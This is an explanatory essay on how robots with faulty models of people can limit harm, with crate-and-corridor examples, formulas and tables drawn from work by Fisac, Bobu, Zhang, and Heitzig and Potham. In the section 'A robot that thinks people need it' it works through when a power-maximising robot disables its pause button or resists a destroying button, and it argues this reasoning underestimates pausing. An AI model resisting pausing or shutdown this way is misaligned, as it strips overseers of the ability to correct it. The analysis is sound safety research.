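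Fisac and colleagues proposed this use of β in 2018 for robots that move near people. As β falls, the robot's predictions of where someone will go spread out, so it leaves that person more room. Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to robots that learn from people's physical corrections. If no aim on the robot's list explains a push well, the robot learns less from it.

A crate robot can tell from low confidence that its model of Ana is missing something, but not what. Ana's sideways steps are equally wasteful for both listed goals, so each keeps a probability of 50%, and the corridor's total stays at 4. The robot still estimates a loss of 0 from putting the crate in front of the window seat. Once its confidence drops, it needs a second fallback, such as asking Ana where she is going.

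Like Masters and Sardina's correction, this check doesn't catch the wet-floor mistake, because Ana's step fits the wrong goal. It also can't reveal someone the robot hasn't detected, because the robot has no behaviour from that person to check.

Waiting helps with the wet floor. If the robot holds on to its crate until Ana takes a step back towards the store, the two steps cancel out, the corridor's total returns to 4, and the robot leaves the corridor clear. But by waiting, the robot learns nothing about people who come only at night.

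### Doing nothing, or only what can be undone

A robot that does nothing can't block a corridor, however wrong its model is, but it can still harm people who rely on it. Suppose a robot opens a heavy door for Ben every morning, and the owner has removed the ramp at the other entrance because nobody used it any more. If the robot stops, Ben can't get in and loses 10.

A penalty with a stepwise baseline misses this because it defines the loss from doing nothing as 0. A baseline in which the robot had never existed would count Ben's loss, since the ramp would still be there. But the robot would then have to simulate how everyone would have managed without it.

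Heitzig and Potham suggest preventing such dependence. The designer adds a small chance at every step that the robot breaks down, temporarily or for good, and the robot plans for this. Suppose it can either open the door for Ben, which is worth 10 to him on days when the robot works, or fit a handle he can use himself, which is worth 8 every day. If the chance of a breakdown on any day is above 20%, fitting the handle is better, and the robot can then stop without harming him.

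Limiting an agent to reversible acts is less drastic than having it do nothing. Zhang and colleagues extended their 2018 method so that a user can permit a change as long as the agent undoes it before finishing, for example by closing a door it has opened. This is enough for a user who needs the door closed at night, but not for one whose cat gets out while the door is open.

Similarly, the crate robot could block the corridor and lift the crate aside whenever Ana comes. Her loss would be 0.5 when it responds and 8 when it doesn't. This is better than the cupboard spot only if the robot responds more than 93% of the time, and it can't respond when it fails to detect her.

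### Optimising less hard

Instead of always taking the best-scoring action, Heitzig and Potham's robot chooses with probabilities

P(a) ∝ 2^(β_r · Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after action *a*. The parameter β_r sets how strictly the robot maximises Q(a). An action that scores one bit higher is 2^β_r times as likely to be chosen. They recommend a finite β_r because errors in the model or gaps in the measure make some actions seem to increase people's power when they don't. If β_r is too low, however, the robot too often takes actions that it correctly expects to do harm. In 2025 they also justified the randomness as exploration that could improve the robot's model.

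The table applies the rule to the crate, with minus the estimated total as the score. It shows the average true total.

| β_r | Model correct | Ana undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 5.60 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 7.79 |
| No limit (always the best score) | 1 | 8 |

With β_r = 1, the robot does worse by 0.38 when its model is correct and better by 2.4 when it has missed Ana, so the randomness helps on average if the chance of missing her is above about 14%. With β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 gridworld, the randomness makes almost no difference here. Soft choice moves the crate out of Ana's way only by chance, and if most of the alternatives were harmful too, it would often pick one of those.

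### A robot that thinks people need it

People can also correct a wrong model by pausing the robot, if it lets them. Heitzig and Potham's robot may disable its pause button if it overestimates how often a person would press it, and also if it overestimates how much she needs its help. Let *d* be the bits of power that its help gives her, and *p* the probability that she pauses it at each step. A working pause button gives her one extra bit, because she can choose whether the robot runs, but each time she presses it she loses the *d* bits of help. When her power is large, the robot leaves the button working roughly if

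p · γ · d < 1

Suppose γ is 0.99, *d* is 10 and she would pause the robot 7% of the time. The left-hand side is 0.69, so the robot does not disable the button. If it wrongly believes that its help is worth 20 bits, the left-hand side is 1.39 and it disables the button. A robot that overestimates how much people depend on it therefore removes one way of correcting that mistake.

The condition for leaving a button alone is much stricter if the button destroys the robot, because the loss would be permanent. With *d* = 10 and *p* = 7%, the approximate formula requires the chance that she presses it at each step to be below about 1 in 1,000.

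Heitzig and Potham note that the robot refuses to be paused only when refusing increases human power by their measure, so they find it unclear whether the refusal is undesirable. But the measure relies on the robot's own estimate of *d*. The model also treats pausing as a random event with a fixed probability, whereas a real person would have most reason to pause the robot when it was making a mistake. The model therefore underestimates the value of the pause button.

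These proofs cover a simplified case in which the robot always maximises. In the 2025 experiment, a robot fetched a key and unlocked a door for a simulated person in all five training runs, but there was no pause button. Making people less dependent on the robot in advance would help here too. If they could manage nearly as well without it, so that *d* was 2, the robot would leave the button working up to a *p* of about 50%.

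The table sets the errors against the fallbacks, assuming that the rest of the model is correct.

| Error | Asking the user about changes | Asking for confirmation | Checking whether behaviour fits | Doing nothing | Soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person not detected | Works if the user knows about her | No help | No help | Works unless she relies on the robot | Helps by chance |
| Imaginary person | Works if the user knows nobody is there | No help | May add needless caution | Leaves the work undone | Helps by chance |
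| Goal missing from the list | Works if the user knows the goal and the model includes the feature | No help | Shows that something is missing, but not what | Works unless she relies on the robot | Helps by chance |
| Behaviour that fits the wrong goal | Works if the user knows the real goal | No help | No help | Works unless she relies on the robot | Helps by chance |
| Detour that she doesn't know | Works if the user realises this | No help | Shows a problem only after the robot has blocked her way | Works unless she relies on the robot | Helps by chance |
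| Slip in an order | No help | Works if she doesn't repeat it | No help | Leaves correct orders undone too | Helps by chance |
| Dependence on the robot overestimated | Works if the robot asks how people manage without it | No help | No help | Works, but the robot may resist being paused | May leave the pause button working by chance |
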